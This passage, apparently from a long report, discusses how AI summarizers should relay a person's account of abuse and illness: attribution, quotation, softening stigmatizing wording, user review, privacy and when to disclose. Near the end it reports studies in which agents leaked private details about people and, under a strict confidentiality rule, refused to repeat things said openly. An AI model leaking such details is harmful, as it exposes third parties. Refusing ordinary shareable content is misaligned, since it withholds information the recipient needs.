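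That definition seems too broad. Beach and colleagues excluded verbs that attribute a statement to the patient from their 2025 count because clinicians often use them without expressing doubt. A clinician who drops the verb and writes "She took all her medications" is also vouching for something they didn't see. The problem is greater when the sentence is about someone other than the patient.

| Wording | What a reader may take from it | When to use it |
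|---|---|---|
| "Her husband keeps her bank card" | The writer knows this is true | When the summary has already named her as the source |
| "She says her husband keeps her bank card" | She is the source | In most summaries |
| "She claims her husband keeps her bank card" | The writer doubts her | Never for this account |
| "She alleges that her husband keeps her bank card" | She is making an accusation that she has yet to prove | In formal legal documents, where it is conventional |
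| "She denies chest pain" | To a clinician, she answered no; to others, she may sound defensive | In clinical notes, if somebody asked |

However, Lee and colleagues are right about uneven treatment. Writing "two doctors found" but "she reports" makes the doctors seem more credible than her before the nurse has read what any of them said. "Two doctors told her it was stress" presents the doctors' view as something they said, just like her account. A summary can also give its source once, at the top, and then state her symptoms plainly.

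Attribution is especially useful when people blame themselves. Equally Safe Edinburgh Committee's *Domestic Abuse*, a briefing for non-specialist professionals, says victims often describe abuse as their own fault and notes should make clear that this is the person's belief. It asks writers to use the person's language and avoid summarizing, but also to make the pattern of abuse clear, which can require the interpretation it warns against elsewhere. With only one message to go on, a summarizer can list the bank card, the phone and the rent together and let the caseworker judge whether they form a pattern.

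All this advice draws on legal and professional experience. Isaac and Enos examined what the records contained but didn't study whether better notes changed the result of any case.

### Which words to quote

Readers may take quotation marks as a sneer, even though they ought to be the most faithful form of attribution. For *Testimonial Injustice* (2021), Beach and colleagues read 600 clinic notes to find how doctors conveyed disbelief. One way was to use quotation marks, as in writing that a patient had a "reaction" to a medication. The researchers then counted such features in 9,251 notes. The odds that a note contained quotation marks were 48% higher for Black patients than for White patients, and 22% higher for women than for men.

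The team left quotation marks out of its 2025 study because its count couldn't separate sneering quotations from respectful ones. Isaac and Enos, however, recommend them for recording abuse. These positions are easier to reconcile if the length of the quotation matters. Marks around one word can mean "so-called", while marks around a whole sentence usually mean the person said it. "She felt 'stupid'" is therefore riskier than "She writes, 'I felt stupid for asking, so I stopped going.'"

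A summarizer should quote the woman where a paraphrase would settle something she left open, as with "Some nights I don't see the point." It should also quote her self-blame and anything people may later dispute, such as what her husband told her about the rent. Symptoms and dates rarely need quotation marks. Slang and grammatical mistakes rarely do either, because quoting them can make a person look foolish without telling the recipient anything. "She writes" or "she says" is enough to introduce a quotation. The quoted words must match the account exactly. Software can check this by searching for them, but checking a paraphrase takes a reader's judgment.

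Quoting has its own danger when someone else may read the file. US patients can now see most of their notes online, and so can a partner who has the password. *Intimate Partner Violence and OpenNotes* (Brown, Lovejoy and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which some emergency department notes appeared in patients' online records even though the patients had raised concerns. If the woman's husband found her own sentences there, he would know that she had written them. According to the Boston guidance, clinicians may withhold a note if releasing it could lead to physical harm, and patients can ask them to do so.

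### The account with her words kept

A summarizer that followed this view might send the nurse the following:

> Everything here comes from a message she typed, and nobody has spoken with her. She has had pain low in her pelvis for about three years, and she fainted at work last month. Two doctors told her it was stress. She writes, "I felt stupid for asking, so I stopped going." Her husband keeps her bank card and goes through her phone at night. She writes, "He told me the rent was paid." It was not, and the eviction hearing is in nine days. She also writes, "He says I'm bad with money, and maybe I am." She does not want him to find out that she wrote. Near the end she writes, "I still lay the table every evening as if nothing is wrong. Some nights I don't see the point." She closes with, "I just want someone to believe me about the pain, and I don't want to lose the apartment."

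This is longer than her message. For an account of 120 words, a summarizer that takes this view seriously might as well forward the original, if she agrees and the recipient has time to read it. The approach makes more sense for longer accounts, such as the consultations in the Mayo Clinic study, which averaged 34 minutes.

The short note to the nurse could still use parts of it. Replacing "and she stopped going" with her own sentence about feeling stupid, and adding "She wants someone to believe her about the pain", would make the note 16 words longer. The nurse would then know why she stopped seeing doctors and what might make her stop again.

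## The case for softening language that does harm

A clinic could quote every sentence of the woman's message and still put "difficult patient" at the top, where the next doctor will read it first. Researchers call a professional's wording stigmatizing language when it stereotypes, blames or casts doubt on the person described. Some people want a summarizer to soften such language to protect the speaker from a prejudiced reader. Others want milder wording to protect readers, some of whom spend whole days on accounts of violence and abuse. The evidence for softening language to protect the speaker is much stronger.

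### How wording changes a patient's treatment

In a randomized experiment published in 2018, 413 medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training) at an American teaching hospital read notes about an invented patient. Mr. R was 28, had sickle cell disease (an inherited blood disorder), and had come to the emergency department in severe pain. Some trainees read a neutral note. The rest read a stigmatizing one with the same medical facts but about 20 differences in wording or detail, based on real records from the same hospital. In the neutral note, Mr. R still had pain of 10 out of 10 and was "not tolerating" his oxygen mask. In the stigmatizing note, he was "insisting" that his pain was still 10 out of 10, and he "refuses" the mask. The stigmatizing note also mentioned that he had been hanging out with friends outside a McDonald's.

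Trainees who read the stigmatizing note scored 20.3 on a 7-to-35 scale of attitudes toward the patient, compared with 25.1 for those who read the neutral note. The residents, about 180 of the 413 trainees, also chose his pain medication. On a scale from 2 to 7, where higher numbers mean stronger treatment, they averaged 4.7 after the stigmatizing note and 5.3 after the neutral one. More than half of those who read the stigmatizing note thought its writer had a negative attitude toward Mr. R., but noticing this evidently didn't protect the group from being influenced by it.

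Few real notes contain this many slights, so the usual effect is probably smaller. The experiment also can't show which slights caused the harm. Some of the harm may have come from irrelevant details, such as the mention of McDonald's, which a summarizer should delete rather than reword.

*Biased Language in Simulated Handoffs and Clinician Recall and Attitudes* (Wesevich, Langan and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of biased spoken language. The researchers adapted real handoffs about Black patients that stereotyped, blamed or doubted the patient or family, and wrote a neutral version of each. Then 169 residents and senior medical students at two medical centers each listened to three recordings, randomly assigned to be the biased or neutral version. After each recording, they answered a question about the patient's care, rated their attitude toward the patient and listed three takeaways.

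Listeners' attitude scores averaged 22.9 after the biased versions and 25.2 after the neutral ones, on a scale from 8 to 40. Across all three kinds of bias, 88% of listeners answered the recall question correctly after the biased versions and 92% after the neutral ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When the handoff blamed the patient or family, the figures were 77% and 93%. Stereotypes and doubt made no clear difference to recall.

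Blame may have distracted the listeners. After 53% of biased handoffs, they listed a biased remark or a subjective comment among their takeaways, and those who did so remembered the clinical facts less well. But the neutral versions were sometimes clearer as well as kinder. For one blamed patient, a woman with diabetes, the correct answer was that she could eat once her blood sugar fell below a certain level. In the biased version, this was "You can let her eat if she's bugging you." In the neutral version, the speaker told the listener to order her a diet, which is easier to recognize as an instruction. The effect on attitudes is therefore better established than the effect on recall.

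The scripts came from recordings of residents handing over their patients for the night. The same group analyzed those recordings in *Patient Factors Associated With Biased Language in Nightly Resident Verbal Handoff* (2023). Smith (2023) reports in *Snarky Sign-outs* that 23% of the 302 handoffs contained biased language. Blame appeared in 13%, stereotypes in 11% and doubt in 5%. One resident called an immigrant patient a "mail-order bride". The odds of biased language were 1.7 times as high for Black patients, although the margin of error runs from no difference to three times the odds. UChicago Medicine's *Biased language in clinical handoffs may negatively impact patient care* reports that biased language was also more likely for patients with obesity.

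These remarks seem to be far more common in speech than in the written notes that Beach and colleagues searched. Fewer than 1% of those notes contained any, though the search covered a narrower set of terms. Software that turns a spoken briefing into text could therefore put remarks on file that the doctor would never have typed. Removing them might also save time, since the biased handoffs in the recordings lasted 162 seconds on average, compared with 101 for the others. But complicated patients may both take longer to describe and provoke more remarks.

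### What disturbing material does to moderators

Lewitzka and Takarangi (2026) write in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* that social media moderators judge roughly 700 to 2,000 of the harder cases a day, some of which show beheadings or child abuse. Moderators report anxiety, depression and intrusive memories. Das, Dang and Lease (2020) pointed out in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* that nobody knew how many develop post-traumatic stress disorder. They also note that quotas and constant accuracy checks add to the strain, so showing moderators milder material would remove only part of it.

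Some platforms let moderators blur images or view them in greyscale. Das and colleagues tested several kinds of blur on paid online workers, who sorted images into categories such as "graphic content" and "safe". A fixed blur lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points at medium strength and 27 at full strength. Workers who could lift a strong blur by moving the mouse over part of the image were as accurate as those who saw unblurred images. Only 18% of them expected the job to leave them emotionally drained, compared with 40% of those who saw unblurred images. But each worker judged just nine images and then imagined doing the job full time.

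Blurring disturbing images seems to reduce people's distress while they look at them. In *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023), viewers reported about a third less distress from blurred images than from the originals, although the blur made the images much harder to interpret.

Lewitzka and Takarangi looked for effects that last slightly longer. They randomly assigned 309 people to judge 32 images, most of them disturbing, in their original form, blurred or in greyscale. Anxiety and mood worsened by similar amounts in all three groups. The participants then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind. Neither blur nor greyscale reduced these intrusions. People who saw blurred images said they had tried hard to imagine the missing details, which might explain why the blur didn't help.

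In a second study, 365 people chose their own format, and 70% chose the original images, most often because they wanted to judge accurately. Those who chose blur or greyscale felt no less anxious afterwards than those who chose the originals, and found their intrusive memories more distressing, though they may have been more sensitive to begin with. Accuracy was about the same in every format, but the researchers had adjusted the blur so that people could still recognize the images, and had excluded participants who made too many mistakes.

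A blur that people can remove thus looks more promising than a fixed one, which can reduce accuracy without reliably protecting anyone. None of these trials replaced an image with a written description, which would be closer to what a summarizer does. Das and colleagues mention only press reports that some Facebook moderators could judge certain posts from the text alone.

### Toning down text with a language model

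Text is harder to blur because the harm lies in its meaning. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to replace offensive expressions in Korean news comments with euphemisms. In a comment that blamed women for Korea's "downfall", for instance, that word became "embarrassing moment". Eighty people acting as moderators each judged 100 comments, half of them hate speech. Some moderators saw the originals, some saw the euphemisms, some saw the comments with the group under attack hidden, and the rest saw both changes but could click to reveal the original words.

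People who saw the euphemisms rated the severity of the hate speech at 3.66 out of 5, compared with 3.94 for those who saw the originals. Three-quarters of them said the milder wording had protected their wellbeing, yet their mood and fatigue after the task were no better than anyone else's. They also took 26 minutes on average instead of 18, perhaps because they were trying to work out what the comments had originally said. Their accuracy was 80%, compared with 79% for people who saw the originals.

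A session of under half an hour is weak evidence about a job people do all day. Some participants described another benefit that the mood scales would not have measured. One woman who read the unaltered comments wondered whether the baseball players they attacked had done something wrong, and several people in the other groups felt the changes had kept them from absorbing such opinions.

*What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression* (2025) goes further and proposes AI that rewrites harmful posts to suit each reader. That might work for someone scrolling through social media, who has nothing to decide. It would work poorly for complaints, because two moderators reviewing the same complaint could be reading different versions.

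The case for protecting professional readers is even weaker when they rarely see such accounts. The nurse who receives the woman's message reads one difficult account among many routine requests and needs to know how bad things are.

### When the exact words are the evidence

Suppose the woman joins an online support forum and a stranger starts replying to her posts with "Lovely green door." She has never posted a picture of her home, so the comment suggests that he knows where she lives. She reports him. If the moderator read only a summary saying that another user had complimented her door, he or she would have no reason to act. The moderator needs the stranger's exact words, how often he has written them, and the fact that she has never posted a picture of the door.

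Softening can also hide a threat. If a woman's husband texts her, "Go to that hearing and see what happens," a summarizer might write that he discouraged her from attending. The original could count as intimidation, but the paraphrase could describe a husband who thought the hearing was a waste of time. Whoever handles the complaint has to decide which it was, based mostly on the wording.

Park and colleagues' participants had similar trouble with hate speech. One said she had to know whom a comment was about, because blaming Korea's downfall on criminals would not be hate speech. Others left up comments in which the software had hidden a slur or replaced it with a neutral name, but wanted to delete some of them when they reviewed their decisions. The researchers also foresaw a problem with appeals, since a user would defend the original post to a moderator who had judged a milder version.

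A summarizer can spare the reader without using euphemisms by writing "a message threatening to kill her" and keeping the message itself behind a click. This description is less vivid than the threat but just as serious. To see the exact words, though, the reader has to be willing to click. In Park and colleagues' study, 85% of those who could reveal the original expressions said this helped them judge the comments, but one participant found it less stressful to avoid the originals and revealed them only twice.

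### What milder wording can hide

Critics object that softening makes serious things look less serious, and the lower severity scores in Park and colleagues' study directly measure this. Their participants only had to decide whether to keep or delete a comment, and they could often guess what a euphemism stood for. A nurse deciding whether to see the woman today or next month relies much more on how severe the account sounds. Softening could also be unfair if a model did it more for some people than for others, as the LSE researchers reported Gemma did for women in care summaries.

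Even careful researchers can lose information when they neutralize a text. In Wesevich and colleagues' biased handoff, the woman with diabetes had halved her dose because she was having falls and thought her blood sugar was too low, but had "never actually checked" it. In the neutral version, she halved it "after experiencing hypoglycemic symptoms" (symptoms of low blood sugar). This version omits the falls and presents her guess about their cause as fact. A doctor who heard only the neutral version might not check her for injuries or look for another reason she was falling.

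Another handoff concerned a 13-month-old girl who was not growing properly. Her mother had said she was afraid of overfeeding her daughter. The doctor called this "shocking" and said there was definitely something going on with the mother. The neutral version leaves out those remarks, but it also leaves out the mother's fear. That fear may be the most useful fact in the handoff, because somebody could talk to her about it.

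### Softening the recorder's judgments and keeping the speaker's testimony

The best reply to the critics is to limit what a summarizer may soften. It can remove the judgments of whoever wrote the record, human or machine, such as "shocking", "difficult" or "claims". It keeps the full strength of the speaker's testimony, which covers what she says happened, how she feels and what other people did. Under this rule, the handoff about the baby would omit the doctor's opinion of the mother and keep her fear of overfeeding. The other handoff would still mention the falls and say that the patient had not measured her blood sugar.

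A softened summary should still include the recorder's observations. In a third handoff, a doctor doubted a man who rated his bunion pain 10 out of 10, because tapping the bunions while he looked away didn't seem to hurt. The neutral version omits the tapping. A fairer one would report both his rating and the result of the tapping, without calling him a complainer. Smith raises a related worry that colleagues who avoid biased language might fail to mention real problems such as intoxication. Smith's rule is to say only what one would say in front of the patient, which allows "he had been drinking" but not a joke about it.

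Habit makes some judgments hard to see. Lee and colleagues point out that doctors have written "denies" and "complains" for nearly 200 years and may regard them as impartial. A model that has learned from clinical notes could pick up the same habit. Here is how the rule would apply to a draft note about the woman:

| Wording in the draft or the account | Whose words they are | What the summarizer should do |
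|---|---|---|
| "Complains of pelvic pain" | The recorder's | Write "She has had pelvic pain for about three years" |
| "Non-compliant with follow-up" | The recorder's | Write "She stopped going after two doctors told her it was stress" |
| "Two doctors told me it was stress" | Hers, reporting the doctors' opinion | Keep it, and keep it as the doctors' opinion |
| "My husband keeps my bank card" | Hers | Keep it, with her as the source |
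| "Some nights I don't see the point" | Hers | Keep it at full strength |
| "He says I'm bad with money, and maybe I am" | Hers, repeating her husband's | Keep it, according to the rule |

The rule works well for every row but the last. If the caseworker's note puts that sentence beside the unpaid rent, a hurried reader may conclude that she spent the money. The recorder has added nothing, and the stigmatizing words are in her own testimony. Deleting them would hide that her husband belittles her, which could matter if he is controlling her. The note could instead say, "Her husband keeps her bank card and tells her she is bad with money. She writes that maybe she is." This keeps her doubt and puts it next to a fact that helps explain it.

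Changing the order won't always be enough. Suppose she had also written, "I was a junkie years ago, so they think I'm after pills." A doctor who might prescribe pain relief needs to know about the drug use, but the experiment with Mr. R suggests that a word like "junkie" could lead to weaker treatment. "History of opioid use disorder" sounds more respectful, but it names a type of drug and a diagnosis that she never mentioned. A safer version would be "She says she was addicted to drugs years ago and thinks the doctors suspect her of wanting pills."

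That sentence breaks the rule because it softens her testimony, but it is still the better choice for this reader. A summarizer could make an exception for insults that people apply to themselves, provided the new wording keeps the fact and any doubt they expressed about it. The exception shouldn't extend to what she says about danger or about her husband. Making it also means guessing what she would want. She may have chosen "junkie" because the doctors called her that, or because she is tired of politer words, and the only way to find out is to ask her.

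## The case for letting the person decide what is passed on

Some people would ask the woman about much more than one word. They think the account belongs to her, so the first step is to let her choose what is passed on. In every note so far, somebody else made that choice. She might want the nurse to hear about the pain but not her marriage, or she might think nobody can understand the pain without knowing about the marriage. A summarizer that followed this view would show her the draft for each recipient and let her correct, cut or add to it before sending it.

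### What changes when a confidence moves

People tell a doctor things they would not tell an employer, and they would object if the doctor passed them on. The privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum calls the principle behind this contextual integrity. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argues that moving information violates people's privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which they shared it. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), she describes any movement of information by five elements. One is the transmission principle, which means the terms on which the information moves, such as "in confidence" or "required by law".

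| Element | When the woman types to the chatbot | When a summary goes to the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The woman | The chatbot, or the company that runs it |
| Recipient | The chatbot and the company | The nurse, and anyone who later opens the record |
| Subject | The woman, her husband and two doctors | The same people |
| Type of information | Everything on her mind that evening | A medical history |
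| Transmission principle | She wants help, and her husband must not find out | The clinic's confidentiality rules, and whatever she has agreed to |

Almost every row changes, even if the summary contains only things she wrote. Some of the changes protect her. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) points out that the US health privacy law, HIPAA, does not cover chatbot conversations and that courts can subpoena them. Others expose her, since a clinic may keep its record for years and her husband may have the password to it.

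It is hard to say which norms originally applied to the woman's message. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, argue that nobody has yet established norms for conversations with AI. They therefore start from a strict rule: a company may use a conversation only to reply to the user and must justify any other use. They present this rule as a moral choice, not as a finding about what users expect.

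Users differ in who they think is listening. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States. Six thought mainly of the assistant. They did not expect it to judge them and found it easier to confide in than people. Three thought mainly of the company behind it and shared less than they would with someone they trusted. The first group might be shocked to learn that the assistant had written to a nurse.

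Some evidence suggests that consent matters to users. For *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), Tran, Lu and colleagues asked 300 American ChatGPT users to rate how appropriate it was for someone to share their conversations in 30 scenarios each. Ratings were about 4 points out of 100 lower when nobody had told the user than when someone had asked for consent first. Whether the recipient was a hospital, an insurer or a technology company made no clear difference. But 4 points is a small effect, and the average rating was only 38. The scenarios also involved handing over whole sets of conversations for purposes such as advertising or research, which is very different from sending a nurse a summary the person wants the nurse to have.

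Under contextual integrity, however, the speaker's wishes don't always decide what is passed on. Nissenbaum treats consent as one transmission principle among many and objects to making a person's control the only test of privacy. Anyone judging a new use of information also has to weigh the interests of everyone it affects and the purposes of the setting. In medicine, this weighing can justify telling public health officials about an infection against the patient's wishes. It is also a reason to respect those wishes in most cases, because patients who fear where their information will go may lie to doctors or stay away. The woman has already stayed away once. The stronger argument for asking her is practical, because she knows what she meant and who might hurt her for saying it.

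### A prototype that showed people what it left out

Goel and colleagues explored what such a review might look like in an October 2026 study of 21 American adults with chronic illnesses. Before a 90-minute online interview, each participant described a time when they had been unsure how to explain their health to someone. They then worked through the situation with a prototype that ran on GPT-4o.

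The prototype held an open conversation with participants and broke what they said into separate statements. Participants reviewed the statements and chose which ones the system should use. They then picked an audience, such as a doctor or an employer, and adjusted the tone and level of detail. The model estimated how receptive that audience would be to each statement and how much it would have to distort the statement for them to accept it. It then wrote three versions of the story. A panel called "Didn't Fit" listed what each version left out and the model's reason for omitting it.

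Several participants valued seeing the statements before the model used them. One said this helped make sure the system had understood the situation accurately. Another felt "really understood and heard", and a third said the statements made her feel empowered to speak up. Those feelings matter to someone two doctors have dismissed, but a person can feel understood by a list that contains a mistake. The "Didn't Fit" panel helped one man work out whether the system had dropped something because of the current conversation or because of what it had learned about him earlier.

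Some participants also asked to rewrite single passages or combine parts of different drafts, rather than just choose between finished versions. One complained that AI-written text "doesn't sound like me", while another regarded the result as her own because the system was only giving back what she had put in.

The sharpest complaint came from a man with chronic pancreatitis. A draft for his workplace mentioned certain medications he used, and he thought the model should have accounted for the harm this disclosure could do him. Goel and colleagues suggest that a system should ask for explicit confirmation before it includes details like these. He could object because he saw the draft, but he had to notice the problem himself.

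The study does not show whether review makes summaries better. The researchers used the prototype to prompt discussion. They did not measure its accuracy or how often people removed something the reader needed, and they did not ask any doctors or employers to read the results. The participants had also volunteered for a long, paid interview about illness and AI, so they may have been more patient with the screens than someone writing at midnight would be.

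A review for the woman could be much shorter than the prototype's:

> This is for the clinic nurse. It covers the pain, the fainting, what the two doctors said, and your line about not seeing the point some nights. It also mentions that your husband goes through your phone, and it includes a request that the clinic not text you. It leaves out the bank card, the rent and the hearing. Is anything wrong, and do you want to take anything out or put anything back?

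Even asking for her approval could put her in danger, because her husband could find the draft waiting on her phone and learn exactly what she has said and to whom. The chatbot should ask while she is still in the conversation, send no reminder later, and tell her how to delete the exchange.

### Trusted Contact and the one-sentence summary

A ChatGPT feature passes on far less than any of these notes. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (May 7, 2026) explains that an adult user can name one other adult as a trusted contact. That person receives an invitation describing the role and has a week to accept. Automated systems then look for conversations in which the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger. If they find one, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to talk to the contact first.

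Trained staff then review the situation, which the company aims to do in under an hour. If they agree that it may be serious, the contact receives a short message. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* states that the message tells the contact that the user discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern, and asks the contact to get in touch with the user. It includes no quotations or details from the conversation. According to the same page, staff review the conversation and notify the contact only after the user has received the warning.

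Users therefore decide in advance who will be told and in what circumstances. They can remove the contact at any time, but neither page describes a way to approve or edit a particular message. This gives users much less control than the prototype did, but it requires almost no effort from someone in distress.

The contact doesn't learn whether the user has a plan, what happened that day or how certain the reviewers were. Much of this may not matter to a friend who can phone. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises the contact to find a private moment and, if worried about suicide, to ask about it plainly. The user's answer will be more current than anything in the chat. But a contact who can't reach the user can tell the emergency services almost nothing. A nurse with a full inbox would also struggle to decide how soon to act on such a message.

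Suppose the woman had named her sister. The sister might text, "ChatGPT says you've been talking about suicide," and the husband would read it that night. OpenAI suggests opening with something more general, which would help, but the sister wouldn't know how much that matters. If the woman had added a line when she set up the feature, such as "Call me at work and don't text," it would protect her without revealing anything else.

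If she had named her husband as her contact, perhaps years before he took her bank card, the short message would be much safer than a full summary. He would still learn that she had talked about suicide, but not what she had written about him. A message with few details limits the harm when someone has chosen the wrong contact.

### When people cannot review, or remove too much

People often turn to these tools when they are least able to check the results. Goel and colleagues note that their participants frequently used them during a flare-up, before an important appointment, or while coping with brain fog or distress. If a chatbot asked the woman to approve fifteen statements for each of two recipients, she might agree to everything or close the window.

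The chatbot could confirm only the items where a mistake could do serious harm, which for her would be the sentence about the nights, anything about her husband, and how to reach her safely. Taheri and colleagues discussed controls for each message with eight participants, and four did not want them. Participants preferred broader settings, such as who could see the information and how long the company would keep it.

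Settings chosen in advance also have a weakness. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), Nissenbaum argued that asking for consent wrongly assumes people can understand everything relevant when they choose. The woman may not know that the clinic puts its notes online. A sentence telling her so when she decides would probably help her more than a long privacy policy.

When someone is already speaking to the recipient's organization, the main reason to let them review the summary is to catch mistakes. A patient whose doctor uses an AI scribe, for example, has already chosen to share the information with the clinic. But people can correct a summary only if they know it exists, and asylum seekers in Britain are not told that AI is summarizing their interviews.

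A more serious objection is that people may delete what the recipient most needs to know. The woman might remove the sentence about the nights because she is ashamed of it or fears being taken to a hospital against her will. Cheon and colleagues cite research showing that fear of forced intervention can lead people to hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians. A tenant might leave out an eviction notice he ignored, and his lawyer would first hear of it from the landlord.

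People have always kept things from professionals, though, and if a chatbot overrides them, they may learn to keep things from it too. The chatbot can instead tell the woman that the nurse may use that sentence to decide how soon to see her. If she still removes it, the chatbot can ask her directly what she meant and give her a crisis line. It also shouldn't write anything that her deletion would make misleading, such as "no other concerns". Every summary could include the note "The writer reviewed this and may have left things out", so that the nurse remembers to ask questions but can't tell from the note that this woman removed anything.

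### When danger overrides the person's choice

Some dangers can justify disclosure without the speaker's consent. In *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case, the court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else must take reasonable care to protect that person. Many other rules permit disclosure without requiring it. HIPAA lets clinicians disclose information to prevent a serious and imminent threat, and a federal law on stored communications lets companies do so in emergencies involving death or serious injury.

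Cheon and colleagues used these rules to work out when an AI company could justify reporting a user to the police. They would allow a report only if there is a risk of serious physical harm, a human makes the decision based on facts in the conversation, and the company discloses no more than necessary. The harm should normally be imminent and the target identifiable, but they allow a narrow exception for concrete preparations such as obtaining a weapon. They would refer cases involving a risk of self-harm to crisis support or emergency services, not the police.

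Two cases show why it is hard to set a threshold for telling the police. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police. The account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, the following February. In September 2026, police in Florida arrested a woman for making written threats after she told Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic had found the messages and contacted the authorities. A company that waits for a definite plan can fail to warn of an attack, but reporting someone for words alone can lead to the arrest of a person who would never have carried out the threat.

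Whatever the threshold, people need to know it before they confide. Cheon and colleagues read 27 public documents from six major US companies and found that no company specified which facts would trigger a report to the police, or said it would tell the user afterwards. Only OpenAI stated that humans make the decision. The companies' internal practices may be clearer, but users can't consider them when deciding what to confide if they aren't published.

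The woman threatens nobody, and her sentence about the nights is ambiguous, so these rules give the chatbot little ground for writing to anyone without her agreement. But a nurse who reads that sentence has professional duties and may act on it even if the woman objects. The chatbot should tell the woman this before it sends the note. Other reporting rules could apply if the woman had mentioned children in the home.

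### The other party's privacy and side of the story

The woman can agree to pass on her story, but it is partly about her husband, who has not agreed. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants built around a single user and found that they can involve people who never use them, for example by making sensitive inferences about those people.

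Asking the husband for consent would put the woman at risk, so the summarizer has to protect his privacy another way. It can include only what he did to her that the recipient needs to know. The caseworker needs to know that he keeps her bank card, but probably wouldn't need to know that he spent time in a psychiatric ward at 19, even if she had mentioned it and were happy to share it. The recipient's needs are therefore a better guide than her consent to what the summary should say about him.

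Models may not apply that rule unless told to. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) had language models play people who held private information. The models shared it with people who rightly needed it, but also with people who had no right to it. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) describes a test of an AI agent that held profiles of several people in a shared virtual world. When someone asked about a detail that another person had never mentioned aloud, the agent revealed it 47.5% of the time. An instruction to use only what people had said aloud cut this to 24.4%, and a stricter one that called each profile confidential cut it to 8.8%. But under the stricter instruction, the agent also refused to repeat many things people had said openly. A summarizer with a similar rule might protect the husband by leaving out the bank card.

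Fairness to the husband is a separate problem, because he might tell the story differently. He may have believed the rent was paid, or taken the card after an argument about debts that she doesn't mention. The summarizer can't find out, so attributing the claims to her is fair to him as well. But it shouldn't invent a defense for him.

The other person's absence matters more when the recipient can act against him. A nurse who believes the woman will mostly just treat her pain. A moderator can ban another user based on one complaint, so a summary for a moderator should state plainly that it gives only one side and link to the other user's messages.

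Giving speakers control can make a one-sided account more one-sided. Suppose the husband had gone to the chatbot first. He could complain that his wife is bad with money, then remove any mention of her bank card or phone before the summary went to a caseworker. A note that read "The client manages the household finances because his wife overspends" would present his opinion as a neutral finding. The note should instead read "He says his wife overspends and that he manages the money," and it should tell the caseworker that he reviewed it and may have left things out.

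## Distress, danger and doubt: what to state and what to flag

The four views disagree about how to treat feelings in an account. Someone who wants a short note will treat most feelings as irrelevant, while someone who wants to keep the woman's words may think the laid table is the most informative thing she wrote. People who worry about harmful wording expect any remark about her state of mind to bias the next reader. Those who want her to decide would first ask whether the nurse should hear about her feelings at all. Some of this disagreement goes away once the summarizer separates what she said about her feelings from what somebody saw and what somebody concluded.

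### Reported, observed and inferred emotion

In a case note, "She said she was frightened," "She was crying" and "She is depressed" each need different evidence.

A summarizer may write that a person said she was frightened only if she said so. The woman in the example did not, but the summarizer can report her plea for secrecy and let the nurse draw the conclusion.

A summary should say "She was crying" only if someone observed it, and it should name the observer, as in "The interviewer noted that she cried when the rent came up." A transcript shows this only if whoever made it noted the crying, and a typed message has no observer. If she types "I'm crying as I write this", the summary should say "She writes that she is crying."

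The third sentence is the hardest to justify, because "depressed" is both an everyday word and a diagnosis. If she writes "I'm depressed," the summarizer can write that she says so. Before stating it as a finding, a clinician would want to know how long she has felt this way, what else has changed, and whether an illness or her circumstances explain it better. Eleven sentences typed on one evening can't settle that. If the account includes a diagnosis, the summary can pass it on with its source, such as "She says her doctor diagnosed depression last year." Even a description that sounds like a symptom may mean something else to the person who gives it. *Assessing asylum seekers, refugees and undocumented migrants* recommends that clinicians ask patients what a symptom such as hearing voices means to them.

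Language models that appear to detect depression don't remove the problem. *Large Language Models for Cardiovascular Disease, Cancer, and Mental Disorders* covers 31 studies of depression, in which accuracy ranged from 50% to 97%. The higher figures depend on what counts as a correct answer. In *Ensemble of Domain-Specific Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*, Kallstenius, Duvernoy and colleagues (2026) sorted 60,889 social media posts into nine categories, including depression and suicidal ideation. The correct category was based on the forum a post came from or what its author said about themselves, and no clinician had assessed anyone. Their best system chose the right category 94% of the time, but they warn that this only shows it can distinguish how different communities write. Such a system might recognize that the woman writes like people on a depression forum, but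 she could be tired, in pain and at risk of losing her home without being depressed.

### Why a summary should not call someone calm

Readers also use emotion to decide whom to believe. One example is the emotional victim effect, in which people find a visibly distressed victim more credible than a composed one. *A meta-analysis of the emotional victim effect for female adult rape complainants* (Nitschke, McKimmie and Vanman, 2019) pooled 20 studies in which 3,128 people, including police officers, judges and members of the public, judged women who reported rape. Distress made the women seem more credible, although demeanor is unrelated to honesty or accuracy.

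The effect was small to moderate, which by the usual convention means a gap of roughly 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations. With a gap of that size, between 58% and 69% of people judging a distressed woman would rate her above the average for a composed one, compared with 50% if distress made no difference. Nitschke and colleagues found no sign that professionals were less affected than other people. They also found no clear difference between reading about the woman and watching her, so a written summary probably offers little protection. Many complainants don't become distressed when they give evidence, as Nitschke told the University of Queensland (2019).

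The usual explanation is that people expect someone who has been through something terrible to show it. According to van Doorn and Kunst (2025), in *The ‘emotional defendant effect’*, they treat a lack of emotion as a sign of deception because it breaks that expectation. Salerno-Ferraro and Schuller (2025), in *Exploring the role of emotional demeanor in a preliminary investigation context*, tested the idea with written case summaries. In their first experiment, 420 readers found a person of interest less credible and more suspicious when the summary described an unexpected emotional reaction. A second experiment with 396 people gave the same result and suggested that the effect harms women more.

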